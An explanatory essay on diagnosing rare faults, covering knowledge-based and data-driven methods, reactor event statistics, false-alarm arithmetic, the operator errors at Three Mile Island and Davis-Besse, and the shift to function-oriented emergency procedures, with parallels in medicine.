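# Knowledge-based and data-driven diagnosis where faults are rare, from nuclear power plants to medicine

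## What is fault diagnosis, and why are fault data so scarce?

Fault diagnosis means finding out what has gone wrong in a system from what can be observed. A fault is the failure or disease behind the abnormal readings or symptoms, such as a cracked pipe, a valve that will not close, or an infection. Engineers diagnose faults in power plants, aircraft and chemical works, and doctors do much the same with patients. Diagnosis is harder when the most important faults hardly ever happen, because there are few past cases to learn from. Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for decades, and with some urgency since 1979, when operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania did not realise that a valve was stuck open and part of the reactor's core melted. They have mostly responded by writing down what they know about causes and effects, and more recently by training programs on recorded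 or simulated data. Medical researchers have also tried both approaches.

### Detection and diagnosis

Detecting a fault means noticing that something is wrong, while diagnosing it means finding the fault that explains the observations. For example, a high temperature is enough to show that a patient is ill but is almost useless for finding the cause.

*Assumption-based Design of Hybrid Diagnosis Systems* (Jung and Krysander, 2024) illustrates the difference between detecting a fault and diagnosing it with a lamp and a switch. The switch can stick open or stick closed, and the lamp can break. If the switch is in the closed position and the lamp is dark, we have detected a fault, but either a switch stuck open or a broken lamp would explain it, so the diagnosis should list both as possible causes. If the switch is in the open position and the lamp is lit, only a switch stuck closed can explain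 it. If the switch is in the open position and the lamp is dark, everything looks normal, though the lamp may already be broken.

Each fault has a set of observations that it could produce. A diagnosis is the list of faults whose sets contain what the observer has seen. A fault is detectable if its set holds at least one observation that a healthy system could never produce. It is isolable from another fault if its set holds at least one observation that the other fault could never produce. The stuck-open switch and the broken lamp have identical sets (the lamp is dark whatever the position of the switch), so no method can separate them without another measurement, such as the voltage at the socket. Isolability can also hold in only one direction. A lamp with a loose contact shines on some days, which rules out a dead bulb, but a dead bulb always leaves the lamp dark, which a loose contact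 can also do.

In a real plant nobody knows these sets exactly, so designers approximate them. Jung and Krysander ask that a diagnosis system never reject the true fault and, subject to that, reject as many of the others as it can. These requirements conflict, since a program that always lists every fault never misses the true one but doesn't help anyone identify it.

### The pressurized water reactor

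More than two-thirds of the reactors in service at the end of 2021 were pressurized water reactors, according to *Fault Diagnosis Techniques for Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a review from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In this design, fuel in the core heats water, which pumps circulate through a closed circuit at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. In the steam generator, the hot water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils water in a separate circuit, producing steam that turns the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, keeps the pressure in the closed circuit steady. A relief valve at its top opens if the pressure climbs too high and should close when it falls. The fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core needs water even when the reactor is off. If water escapes from the closed circuit through a break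 or a valve stuck open, this is called a loss-of-coolant accident, and emergency cooling pumps inject more water.

### From written rules to learned classifiers

The simplest control-room tools mostly detect faults without diagnosing them. *Data-Driven Machine Learning for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Nuclear Power Plants* (Hu, Zhou and Liu, 2021) describes two. In one, several sensors measure the same quantity and outvote one that has failed. In the other, an alarm sounds when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The limit is easy to understand, but the alarm misses early faults that have not yet pushed the reading past it.

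Diagnosing a fault from an alarm requires links between faults and symptoms, which can come from people or from examples. A knowledge-based method uses links that people write down or derive from physics and design documents. The simplest form is a list of if–then rules. The Tsinghua review describes an early nuclear program that used nine such rules to distinguish four kinds of accident, including a loss of coolant and a ruptured steam-generator tube. Programs that reason from specialists' knowledge in this way are called expert systems. A causal graph is a diagram of the same sort of knowledge, with arrows that run from causes to effects and carry probabilities. The program can follow the arrows back from abnormal readings to the faults that might have caused them, then forward to see what else each fault should have disturbed. A physical model uses equations to calculate what the instruments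 should show, so a mismatch points towards the part of the plant whose equation no longer holds.

A data-driven method learns the links from recorded or simulated examples. It is usually a classifier. Engineers give it many sets of readings, each labelled with its fault, and it learns to label new readings.

Most real systems mix these approaches, and hybrid methods do so by design. An engineer may use a physical model to compute the mismatches and a trained classifier to interpret them, or feed a neural network's output into an expert system, as researchers were already doing in the early 1990s. Jung and Krysander doubt that the line between model-based and data-driven methods matters much, since both compare measurements with what some model predicts. They care more about whether a method can rule out a fault when it has few or no examples of it, which seems the right question for rare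 faults. Hu and colleagues prefer data-driven methods because these need no prior knowledge of the plant, only past data for training, but in this industry getting that data is most of the difficulty.

### Unseen faults and unlisted faults

An unseen fault is one that experts know is possible but that has no recorded examples. An unlisted fault is one that nobody thought to include in the rules, the graph or the training set.

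Written knowledge helps a good deal in diagnosing unseen faults. At a plant that has never had a ruptured steam-generator tube, an engineer can still work out that a rupture would let water escape the closed circuit, lower the circuit's pressure, raise the level in the damaged steam generator, and release radioactivity into the steam. The engineer can write these effects as a rule or as arrows in a cause-and-effect diagram. A classifier trained only on that plant's records has no ruptures to learn from, though simulated ones may fill the gap.

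The engineer loses most of this advantage when a fault is unlisted, because nobody has written a rule for it. Jung and Krysander distinguish closed-set classifiers, which assume that the list of faults is complete, from open-set classifiers, which can report that a fault may be unknown. A closed-set classifier will label an unlisted fault as one of the listed ones. A rule-based program can make the same mistake if the symptoms happen to satisfy one of its rules. Jung and Krysander point out that designers do not always choose between closed-set and open-set deliberately. Setting up diagnosis as ordinary classification already commits them to a closed set.

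### How rare the faults are

The world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by mid-January 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA counted 417 reactors in operation in July 2026, so the total grows by roughly 400 a year. This experience is spread across many designs and seven decades, which makes it less ample than the total suggests.

The United States publishes unusually detailed counts of what went wrong in its share of those years. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, categorized the unplanned shutdowns from 1988 to 2022 that began while the chain reaction was running. They measured time in reactor critical years, each equal to 8,760 hours with the chain reaction running. The rates in the last column are the counts divided by the number of reactor critical years.

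| Event | Reactors counted | Events | Reactor critical years | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General transient (a shutdown that leaves heat removal unharmed) | Pressurized water | 1,971 | 2,077 | 1.1 years |
| Loss of main feedwater | All | 223 | 3,125 | 14 years |
| Loss of outside electrical power | All | 91 | 3,125 | 34 years |
| Very small loss-of-coolant accident | All | 5 | 3,125 | 625 years |
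| Steam-generator tube rupture | Pressurized water | 3 | 2,077 | 690 years |
| Stuck-open safety relief valve | Pressurized water | 2 | 2,077 | 1,040 years |

A program trained on this record would get more than 650 harmless shutdowns for every ruptured tube. Three ruptures are also too few to show how ruptures vary, since a tube can fail at any power level, by any amount, and with other equipment out of service. The last row does not include the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island because the count starts nine years after that accident.

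Larger breaks are rarer still, and their published rates rest partly on judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its estimates from a panel of experts in 2008. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, checked them for the commission by simulating the growth of cracks in the pipes and by counting real cracks and leaks that might have come before a break. For one of the biggest pipes, 30 inches across, no simulated history ended in a loss-of-coolant accident, so they could report only an upper bound. The counting method put the rates of larger breaks at least ten times lower than the panel had. But this method also needs the chance that a crack leads to a break, which the team calculated by dividing the panel's accident rate by the older rate of cracks. The new estimate therefore combines fresh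 data with the experts' opinion.

Failure data are less scarce for pumps and valves. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives US records for 2006 to 2020. Motor-operated valves failed to open or close 346 times in 593,626 attempts, and motor-driven pumps that normally stand idle failed to start 227 times in 410,593 attempts. The report also covers the flow, level, pressure and temperature sensors that can trigger a shutdown. Drift in a sensor can also be detected by comparing its readings with those of neighbouring sensors. Plants can collect these data because they test the equipment repeatedly.

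These records support good estimates of how often a part breaks, but they contain very little about how readings across the whole plant look when a broken part starts an accident, which is the pattern a diagnostic program has to recognise. Ma and colleagues warn that even the failure rates, when drawn mainly from tests, may not apply to a pump that has to restart during a real emergency. The records also cover some equipment less well than others. Digital control systems are spreading, but Liu, Ma and Lane reviewed US operating experience with them and found it too limited for easy estimates of their reliability. Data are also scarce for classifying past events. *A knowledge-informed large language model framework*, a paper on classifying events that begin while a US reactor is shut down, attributes the weak results of earlier programs to missing labelled data, uneven numbers of each event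 type and wrong labels, and uses a hybrid method instead.

### What an empty record proves

Many of the faults engineers list have never been observed, but their rates may still be above zero. If a fault occurs at a steady rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *N* years is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after *N* years without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N* per year. After 10,000 event-free years, for example, the bound is about 3 in 10,000 per year.

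A period without a fault proves little about the fault's rate. American pressurized water reactors had no tube rupture between 2013 and 2022, over 592 critical years. That decade alone gives an upper bound of about 5 ruptures per thousand years, some three times the rate in the longer record, so it is no evidence that ruptures have become rarer, though they may have. Even a fault that has never occurred in the world's 20,551 reactor-years could still have a rate of one in 6,850 reactor-years. With 417 reactors running, that would mean one somewhere in the world about every sixteen years.

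Analysts who need a single number rather than a bound often add half an event to the count. Johnson and Ma do this for tube ruptures. Ma and colleagues do the same for check valves, which let water flow only one way. No valve failed to open in 44,791 attempts, and the added half gives a failure rate of about 1 in 90,000. Adding half an event is a reasonable convention, but when the count is zero, it is the only reason the estimate is above zero.

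### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

The rarity of faults also means that even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, and a detector checks for it every hour, never misses it, and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. With 8,760 checks a year, the detector gives about 0.88 false alarms a year, or about 8,760 for each real fault.

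Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer. The odds of a fault after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the alarm is with the fault than without it. Before the alarm, the odds that the fault begins in any given hour are 1 to 87.6 million. The alarm is strong evidence, being 10,000 times more likely with the fault than without it, but it raises the odds only to 1 to 8,760, so the fault is still very unlikely.

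A plant has to watch for many faults, so even detectors that each raise only about one false alarm a year become a burden. A hundred of them would raise 88 alarms a year, nearly all false. The problem is smaller for common faults. In 2022 US pressurized water reactors had general transients at a rate of 0.37 a year, and if the same detector were aimed at those, about three in ten of its alarms would be real.

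One remedy is more evidence. If a second detector of the same quality also raised an alarm, the odds of a real fault would be slightly better than even, provided that the two detectors' false alarms were independent. That is a large assumption in a plant where both may depend on one sensor or power supply. The other remedy is a far lower false-alarm rate. To average one false alarm per real fault, the detector would have to err in only one of every 87.6 million checks. By the 3/*N* rule, showing that it meets this rate would take about 30,000 reactor-years of hourly records without a false alarm, more than the world's reactors have accumulated.

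### Why pooling records helps only partly

The figures above combine records from all the plants to make up for scarce data. This works to the extent that the plants are alike, but they differ in design, age, pipe material, water chemistry, maintenance, instruments and climate. For common equipment, Ma and colleagues could measure how much failure rates vary between plants. From the 5th to the 95th percentile of plants, the rate varies about tenfold for motor-operated valves and slightly more for standby pumps. An industry average can therefore be several times too high or too low for a particular plant.

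Nobody can measure the variation between plants for rare events. Johnson and Ma estimate it where they have enough events. They had only three tube ruptures and two very small losses of coolant in the periods they used, so for these they treat all plants as the same. They have no alternative, but this assumption is least tested for the accidents that people worry about most.

Records also become less comparable over time. Johnson and Ma needed only data from 2016 to 2020 to estimate the current rate of general transients, but for tube ruptures they had to go back to 1988, to plants whose materials and maintenance have since changed. The causes of a fault can change too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) attributes 16 percent of US losses of outside power to weather from 1987 to 2008, and 33 percent from 2009 to 2023. A program that had learned the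 older proportions would initially assign too low a probability to weather as the cause.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and those it handles in use. It can occur when the system is moved to another plant, when a sensor is replaced, or after twenty years of operation. Learned methods are more vulnerable to it than written rules, and the Tsinghua review calls trained programs unreliable outside the situations they were trained on. But a written rule that gives a pressure threshold for one plant may also be wrong at another, although the causal link behind it, that a leak lowers pressure, still holds.

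### Thin data in medicine

Medicine has a similar shortage. There are several thousand rare diseases, and a doctor may never see most of them. The few patients with any one disease are spread over many hospitals, which order different tests and record the results differently. The patients also vary in age, ancestry and other illnesses, so pooling their data raises the same problems as pooling data from reactors. Records may also be mislabelled, because a patient whose rare disease nobody recognised is listed under a common one. False alarms can outnumber real cases in medicine too. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, and a test never misses it but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, then testing a city of 100,000 people produces about a hundred false positives and one real case.

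## Why did the operators at Three Mile Island misread the accident?

The operators at Three Mile Island missed a relief valve that had stuck open. This fault was not especially rare, as it had already happened nine times at plants with reactors from the same vendor, Babcock & Wilcox. The crew had an emergency procedure for it but took 2 hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, gives the fullest account of why they took so long.

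### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators began to stop. The steam generators could no longer remove the reactor's heat, so the water in the closed circuit heated up, expanded and compressed the steam at the top of the pressurizer. At 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 above normal, the relief valve opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but the fuel kept producing about 6 percent of its earlier heat.

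The valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light would have looked the same if the valve had stuck open. It had been installed because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

Meanwhile three emergency pumps had started, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the panel could have alerted the operators. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. One of them, Craig Faust, found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it meant the crew had a second fault to diagnose while the relief valve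 was still leaking.

The pressure in the closed circuit kept falling, while the water level in the pressurizer dipped and then began to rise. After two minutes, two high-pressure injection pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes after that, another operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew later also began draining water out of the circuit. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection.

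### Why the level rose while water was escaping

In normal operation, the pressurizer is the only part of the closed circuit that contains steam. The rest is full of water, so the water level in the pressurizer is a good measure of how much water the whole circuit holds. If a pipe full of water leaks, the level and the pressure fall together.

A leak at the top of the pressurizer behaves differently because steam escapes first. The pressure falls, and water from the rest of the circuit moves up into the pressurizer. If the pressure falls far enough, water elsewhere in the circuit starts to boil. Water at 600°F, for example, is liquid at the normal pressure but boils below about 1,540 psi. At that pressure, each gallon that boils becomes about eleven gallons of steam and displaces about ten gallons of water. The displaced water can only go into the pressurizer, where steam leaving through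 the valve makes room for it. The water level in the pressurizer can therefore rise to the top of the gauge while the reactor is running short of water.

At Three Mile Island the level rose for several reasons in succession. It turned upward 48 seconds into the accident because pumps were adding more water than the valve was letting out, so the operators at first interpreted it roughly correctly. Once the steam generators had boiled dry, the water in the circuit heated up again and expanded. That water began to boil after five and a half minutes, about a minute after Frederick cut the injection, and the boiling drove the level higher still. This seemed to the crew to confirm that the circuit had too much water.

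The operators' training had also taught them never to let the system "go solid", meaning never to let water fill the pressurizer completely. Steam compresses easily and water hardly does, so without a cushion of steam, a little extra water or heat can make the pressure jump, which could damage the system. Frederick recalled thinking, "We were soon going to have a solid system." The rule was sensible in normal running, and it did no harm when a water-filled pipe leaked, because the level would be falling anyway. But when the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the rule led the operators to withhold water from a reactor that was losing it. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the circuit could hold.

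Pressure and temperature together determine whether water boils, so the operators could have recognized the boiling from their instruments, but they had to combine the two readings themselves. The Kemeny Commission noted that nothing in the control room showed directly that the water was turning to steam. The crew knew in general terms what boiling in the circuit was, but nobody had trained them in its dangers, although the plant's owner believed that it had happened there a year earlier.

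### Two hours of missed evidence

Other symptoms of the leak appeared over the next two hours, some of them in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.

| What the crew could observe | How they explained it or responded | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pipe from the relief valve at about 230°F (recorded peak 285°F) | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening | Steam and water flowing through the open valve |
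| High water in the containment building's sump, from 4:11 a.m. | Source unknown, so they stopped the sump pumps | Water from the valve, which had overfilled its drain tank |
| Neutron count in the core above normal, 4:20 a.m. | They did not recognise its significance | Steam bubbles pushing water away from the fuel |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | They turned on coolers and fans | Heat and steam from the valve |
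| Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps, soon after 5 a.m. | A danger to the pumps, which they shut down | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

A stuck-open valve explains every row of the table. The crew dealt with the symptoms one at a time, which is natural but a poor way to diagnose, because almost any single reading has a harmless explanation. The table makes the problem look easier than it was, since it leaves out everything else that was happening. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the Kemeny Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said later. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Several instruments went off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

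The control room was a problem even on ordinary days. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility did nothing.

The drain pipe is the most instructive case because the crew had correct written rules for it. One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. Another required the operators to close the block valve, a backup that could seal off the same line, once the pipe reached 130°F. Following either would probably have ended the accident. But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, could remember earlier readings of just over 200°F. Nobody had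 closed the block valve then, and nothing bad had happened. The crew had in effect learned from experience to ignore the rule, as people learn to ignore a detector that gives mostly false alarms.

The other procedures were weaker. The one for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that the open valve would cause a loss-of-coolant accident, which would continue until someone closed the block valve. The procedure for loss-of-coolant accidents contained an error because the utility had misread an analysis by Babcock & Wilcox. So the procedures covered the stuck valve as a known fault but did not fully describe its consequences.

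### What the simulator taught

The operators did part of their training at Babcock & Wilcox, on a mock control console that simulated a plant. The Kemeny Commission found that this simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so operators training on it never saw the pattern they would face on 28 March. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and was as puzzled as the crew. He had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low, and said that the two "have always performed consistently."

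Simulator sessions also did not cover accidents with several failures at once. On the day of the accident, the normal feedwater had stopped, valves on the emergency supply were closed and a relief valve was stuck open. The Kemeny Commission traced this gap in training to licensing. Licence applicants concentrated on the consequences of single failures, so the training did too. Responsibility for training was split between the utility and the vendor, and the vendor's instructors did not know exactly which procedures the plant was using.

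The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had concentrated on large breaks as well. Large breaks happen too fast for operators to do much, so they require little diagnosis. But a 1974 government study had already shown that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by the time it happened.

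None of this showed up in the examinations. The training met the NRC's standard, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average on its licensing tests. Such tests can establish that operators have learned what their teachers believe, but in this case what the teachers believed was wrong. After the accident, the NRC's *Task I.A.4* called for a study of the weaknesses of simulators, as part of an effort to give operators practice with combinations of failures and errors.

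### The same fault at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost its feedwater. The relief valve opened and stuck, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators turned off the high-pressure injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. All five licensed operators involved either took part in the decision to turn off the injection or went along with it. They were reluctant to restart it even after they had worked out why the level was off the scale.

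About twenty minutes after the valve stuck, the crew closed the block valve, and the plant suffered no serious consequences. The reactor had also been running at only 9 percent power, so its fuel gave off far less heat. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

Several people saw the danger. On 1 November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox employee named Kelly wrote a memo saying that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection without regard to pressure, and suggested guidelines. A colleague named Walters consulted the training department and replied on 10 November that the operators had acted as trained. Walters also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction in any loss-of-coolant accident. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators might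 make the same mistake as those at Davis-Besse.

The strongest warning came thirteen months before the accident, when a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the Davis-Besse crew had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, that only luck had prevented a serious accident, and that operators urgently needed clear instructions. The Kemeny Commission found that the warning led to no new instructions. In April 1978 Babcock & Wilcox also received an analysis of rising level and falling pressure by an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another electric utility. The company took nine months to respond and never passed the concern on to its customers. The NRC received the same analysis and notified no one.

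The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not settle them or get the lessons to those who needed them. Three Mile Island also had a poor system for learning from other plants. Analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from those plants, summaries could take months to reach the training department, and operators had one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere.

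Derivan argues instead that the people who read the early warnings did not understand them. Kelly's memo did not mention that the water level had risen because water was boiling elsewhere in the circuit. A reader who believed that level and pressure always fall together would therefore have thought that the crew had followed its training and that nothing needed to change. The two explanations are compatible, since poor communication channels explain why the utilities never heard of Davis-Besse, and the mistaken belief explains why the vendor's own staff heard of it but did not act.

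### How much "operator error" explains

Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause because the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the injection on. The Kemeny Commission agreed about the injection but thought that this did not explain the fundamental causes. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the accident serious, and attributed that action to poor training, unclear procedures, failure to learn from earlier incidents and a badly designed control room. It was convinced that these problems made such an accident "eventually inevitable."

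Derivan thinks this is still too hard on the operators. By his count, about a dozen of them, at two plants eighteen months apart, made the same choice, believing it was right. The vendor would fail candidates on its certification exam for not controlling the injection as taught. He compares the operators to drivers who learn on a faulty simulator to steer the wrong way in a skid and are then blamed for crashing on ice. He criticizes both the Kemeny Commission and the NRC's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, for discussing the flaws in simulator training without plainly stating that the vendor had misunderstood how its reactor would respond to this leak.

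Derivan has a personal stake, having led a crew that made the same mistake, and he admits he is speculating when he suggests that the investigators held back because of a coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and the vendor. He also overstates the omission, since the Kemeny Commission did say that the lack of understanding extended to the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. But his argument from numbers is a good one, because when separate crews make the same mistake, the most likely cause is something they share, in this case their training.

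The operators' training explains their decision to cut the injection well, but it explains the next two hours less well. The Davis-Besse crew had the same kind of training and found their stuck valve in about twenty minutes. At Three Mile Island, the panel light, the leaky drain pipe and the many alarms made the valve harder to find. The engineers and managers who came to help did not recognise the problem quickly either, so it is hard to blame the four men on shift.

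Someone finally closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. The vendor's site representative had asked during a conference call at about six whether it was shut. Frederick once testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time said the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The crew did not turn the high-pressure injection back on for almost another hour, so they had probably stopped the leak without realizing there had been one.

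## How can operators keep a plant safe without naming the fault?

The operators at Three Mile Island could have saved the core without finding the stuck valve by leaving the high-pressure injection on. After the accident, vendors and regulators rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could protect the core by acting on the readings before they knew the cause, and in some cases without ever learning it.

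### Procedures that began with a diagnosis

Before 1979, a plant typically had a separate emergency procedure for each event on a list, such as a loss of feedwater or a broken steam pipe. The events came from the safety report, the analysis that supports a plant's licence, and were mostly single failures. When an accident began, the operators had to decide which event explained the readings, perform the immediate actions for that event from memory, and then follow the matching written procedure for the rest.

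*Abnormal transient operating procedures for nuclear power plants* (Kelly and Williams, 1981) describes how operators could go wrong when they had to identify the event before choosing a procedure. Kelly was an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, probably the same Kelly who had written the 1977 memo about Davis-Besse. An operator might mistake a small loss-of-coolant accident for a small steam-line break, since both can happen inside the reactor building, then follow the wrong procedure and discover the mistake only well into the accident. If no procedure covered the event, the operator had only experience to rely on.

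Combined faults were harder to handle. If a steam safety valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater, two procedures applied that could conflict, and the operator had no convenient way to move between them. Writing a procedure for every combination is impractical. A plant with 20 possible faults would need 20 procedures for single faults, 190 for pairs and 1,140 for triples, and operators would find it harder to pick the right one. Kelly and Williams suspected that most operators first brought the plant under control by training and intuition, without a procedure, then looked for the closest one to see whether they had missed anything.

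Babcock & Wilcox also searched its existing procedures and found few single alarms or readings that pointed to only one event. Many faults therefore cannot be told apart in the early minutes, yet the old procedures required a diagnosis then, when operators had the least evidence for one. Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, lists five errors that people made at Three Mile Island after the accident began, all of them failures or delays in recognising what was happening.

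### Symptoms, functions and states

The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) defines three alternatives to event-based procedures. All three are based on the observation that operators can generally decide what to do next without knowing which events have occurred or in what order. Engineers often call all three symptom-based, but the IAEA distinguishes them by how much operators combine readings before acting.

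| Approach | What the operators work out | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Event-oriented | Which event, or class of events, started the accident | Follow the procedure for that event |
| Symptom-oriented | Which readings have crossed a limit, taking each separately | Bring each reading back within its limit |
| Function-oriented | Which safety function is lost or threatened, from all the readings that bear on it | Restore that function |
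| State-oriented | What state the plant is in, from all the functions together | Follow the strategy for that state |

A safety function is something the plant must maintain to prevent harm, such as cooling the core. Plants divide these functions differently, but the lists are always short. The three newer approaches are also more alike than you would expect from their names, and the IAEA calls them very similar.

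### One cycle, step by step

Function-oriented procedures work as a loop. In the version that the IAEA describes, one person, who need not be operating the plant, monitors several functions: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough water in the closed circuit, controlling its pressure, and providing somewhere for the heat to go. Each function has a status tree, a chart used to judge the function's state from a few key readings. The person works through the trees one at a time, moving to the next if the function is safe and starting again after the last.

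If a function is threatened or lost, the tree leads to one of several restoration procedures for that function, depending on the kind and severity of the threat. The crew suspends any event-based procedure until it has restored the function. It then makes a fresh diagnosis and returns to an event-based procedure, possibly a different one.

Suppose the normal and emergency feedwater have both failed. The steam generators boil dry and can no longer remove heat from the core. Under Babcock & Wilcox's *Abnormal Transient Operating Guideline (ATOG)* (1981), the crew first tries to restore the emergency feedwater. If this fails, the crew doesn't stop to repair it. They use the high-pressure injection pumps and open the relief valve, so that cool water flows in and hot water flows out. This is the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, but with the injection running, opening it cools the core.

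The Babcock & Wilcox guidelines are symptom-oriented in the IAEA's terms and use only three symptoms. The crew checks whether the water in the closed circuit is safely below its boiling point, whether too little heat is passing to the steam generators, and whether too much is. A screen plots the reactor's temperature against its pressure, with a curve marking where water boils. A second line, slightly to the safe side of the curve, allows for instrument error. If the plotted point crosses that line, the crew makes every effort to get the water safely below boiling again, whatever the cause.

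Kelly and Williams replayed the first twenty minutes of Three Mile Island on this display. The point crossed the safety line about a minute before the operators cut the injection. After 15 to 20 minutes, with feedwater restored, heat was flowing to the steam generators almost normally again, but the point was still on the unsafe side of the line. A crew using the display would have had a clear reason to keep the injection pumps on, without combining pressure and temperature in their heads or suspecting the valve. The test favored the display, since the vendor designed it after studying the accident.

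### The next accident will be different

Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981) argued in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* that a procedure for a stuck relief valve would not be enough, even though it would have dealt with Three Mile Island, because the next serious threat would follow a different sequence. A safety analysis predicts the outcome of an event from what starts it, the plant's design, the plant's condition beforehand, and the operators' actions. If any of these differs from what the analysts assumed, the prediction is less reliable. At Three Mile Island, the feedwater valves were closed and the operators reduced injection, both contrary to the assumptions.

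Corcoran and colleagues identified ten functions that prevent the core from melting, keep the containment building intact, stop radioactivity escaping by indirect routes, and keep the supporting equipment running. The operator works through these functions as a hierarchy, even when the event is impossible to identify. Corcoran and colleagues call a way of accomplishing a function a success path, and plants have at least two potential paths for each function. Whether a path will work depends on which systems are operable and whether conditions are within their design range, so the operator still needs to know a good deal about the equipment.

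### What the procedures encode

These procedures are also knowledge-based, but they link functions, readings and actions, whereas the older ones linked faults and symptoms. Working out the new links took at least as much work. Babcock & Wilcox began with five events, including a loss of feedwater and a ruptured steam-generator tube, and drew trees of the further failures and operator errors that could follow each. Engineers picked 32 paths through the trees for computer simulation, then found that many gave repetitive results. Many combinations of failures produced only a few patterns of unbalanced heat flow, so three symptoms could be enough.

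The engineers also proposed letting a crew without feedwater wait until the reactor water neared boiling before opening the relief valve. The simulation showed that this could take 35 or 40 minutes, longer than an earlier limit of 20, so they changed the instruction.

Encoding safety functions makes unlisted faults much less dangerous. Even a fault nobody thought of can damage the core only through lost water, lost cooling or an uncontrolled chain reaction, and the crew can respond to any of these. But the encoded knowledge can still be wrong. If the engineers of 1978 had written a status tree for the amount of water in the reactor, they might well have based it on the water level in the pressurizer, since the vendor's staff believed that level and pressure fall together. A crew following that tree would have cut the injection, as the real crew did. The new procedures therefore depended on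 correcting the physics as well as changing the format.

### Why plants kept the old procedures

Event-based procedures have an advantage when the diagnosis is right, because they can specify the best actions for that fault. Restoring a function keeps the core safe but may not be the best way to end the accident. When a steam-generator tube ruptures, for example, the crew needs to take specific steps at the damaged steam generator to stop the leak into the steam. Even Babcock & Wilcox's guidelines, which were designed to avoid naming faults, have a section for this fault. The IAEA therefore recommended using both kinds of procedure, with the function-based ones covering accidents that nobody has diagnosed or anticipated.

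One design kept the event-based approach but automated the diagnosis. Its circuits lit a lamp for the procedure to use, and they were wired so that only one lamp could light at a time. For breaks in the steam and feedwater pipes alone, 20 signals led to 11 procedures. The crew doesn't have to choose a procedure under stress, but someone still has to think of each combination beforehand.

Two sets of procedures can conflict, so the IAEA's rule is that if a safety function needs restoring, the procedure for restoring it takes priority over all others. In one country, the control-room operators follow the event-based procedure while an extra member of the shift, the shift technical adviser, separately monitors the plant's overall state. When the readings meet set criteria, the adviser orders the operators to switch procedures. The adviser does not have to defend an earlier diagnosis, and the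 IAEA regarded this kind of human redundancy as necessary for catching errors.

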